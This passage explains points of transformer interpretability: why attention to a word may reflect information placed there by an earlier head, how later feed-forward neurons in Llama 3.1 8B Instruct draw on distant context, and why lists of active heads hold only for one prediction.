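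Even when the search leads to one head, the word it attends to may not be the source of the information. Luger and colleagues describe a head that attended from the word "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a". An earlier head had written information about Zambia at that position. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to the "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. Tracing the cause required examining the earlier head as well, because a map of late attention alone would have shown only the link to "a".

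The feed-forward blocks in a layer can still be complex when its attention heads are idle. Arora and colleagues sampled 128 neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and measured how much of each neuron's activation came from nearby words, excluding the BOS token. The eight preceding tokens explained the activations well only in the first three layers. Neurons in later layers depended increasingly on more distant text, which earlier heads could have moved to the neurons' position. A late feed-forward block can combine this information even if every head in its layer is dormant.

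The list of active heads applies only to the prediction for which it was measured. One more word can trigger an idle head, so the next prediction needs a new measurement, even within the same sentence.
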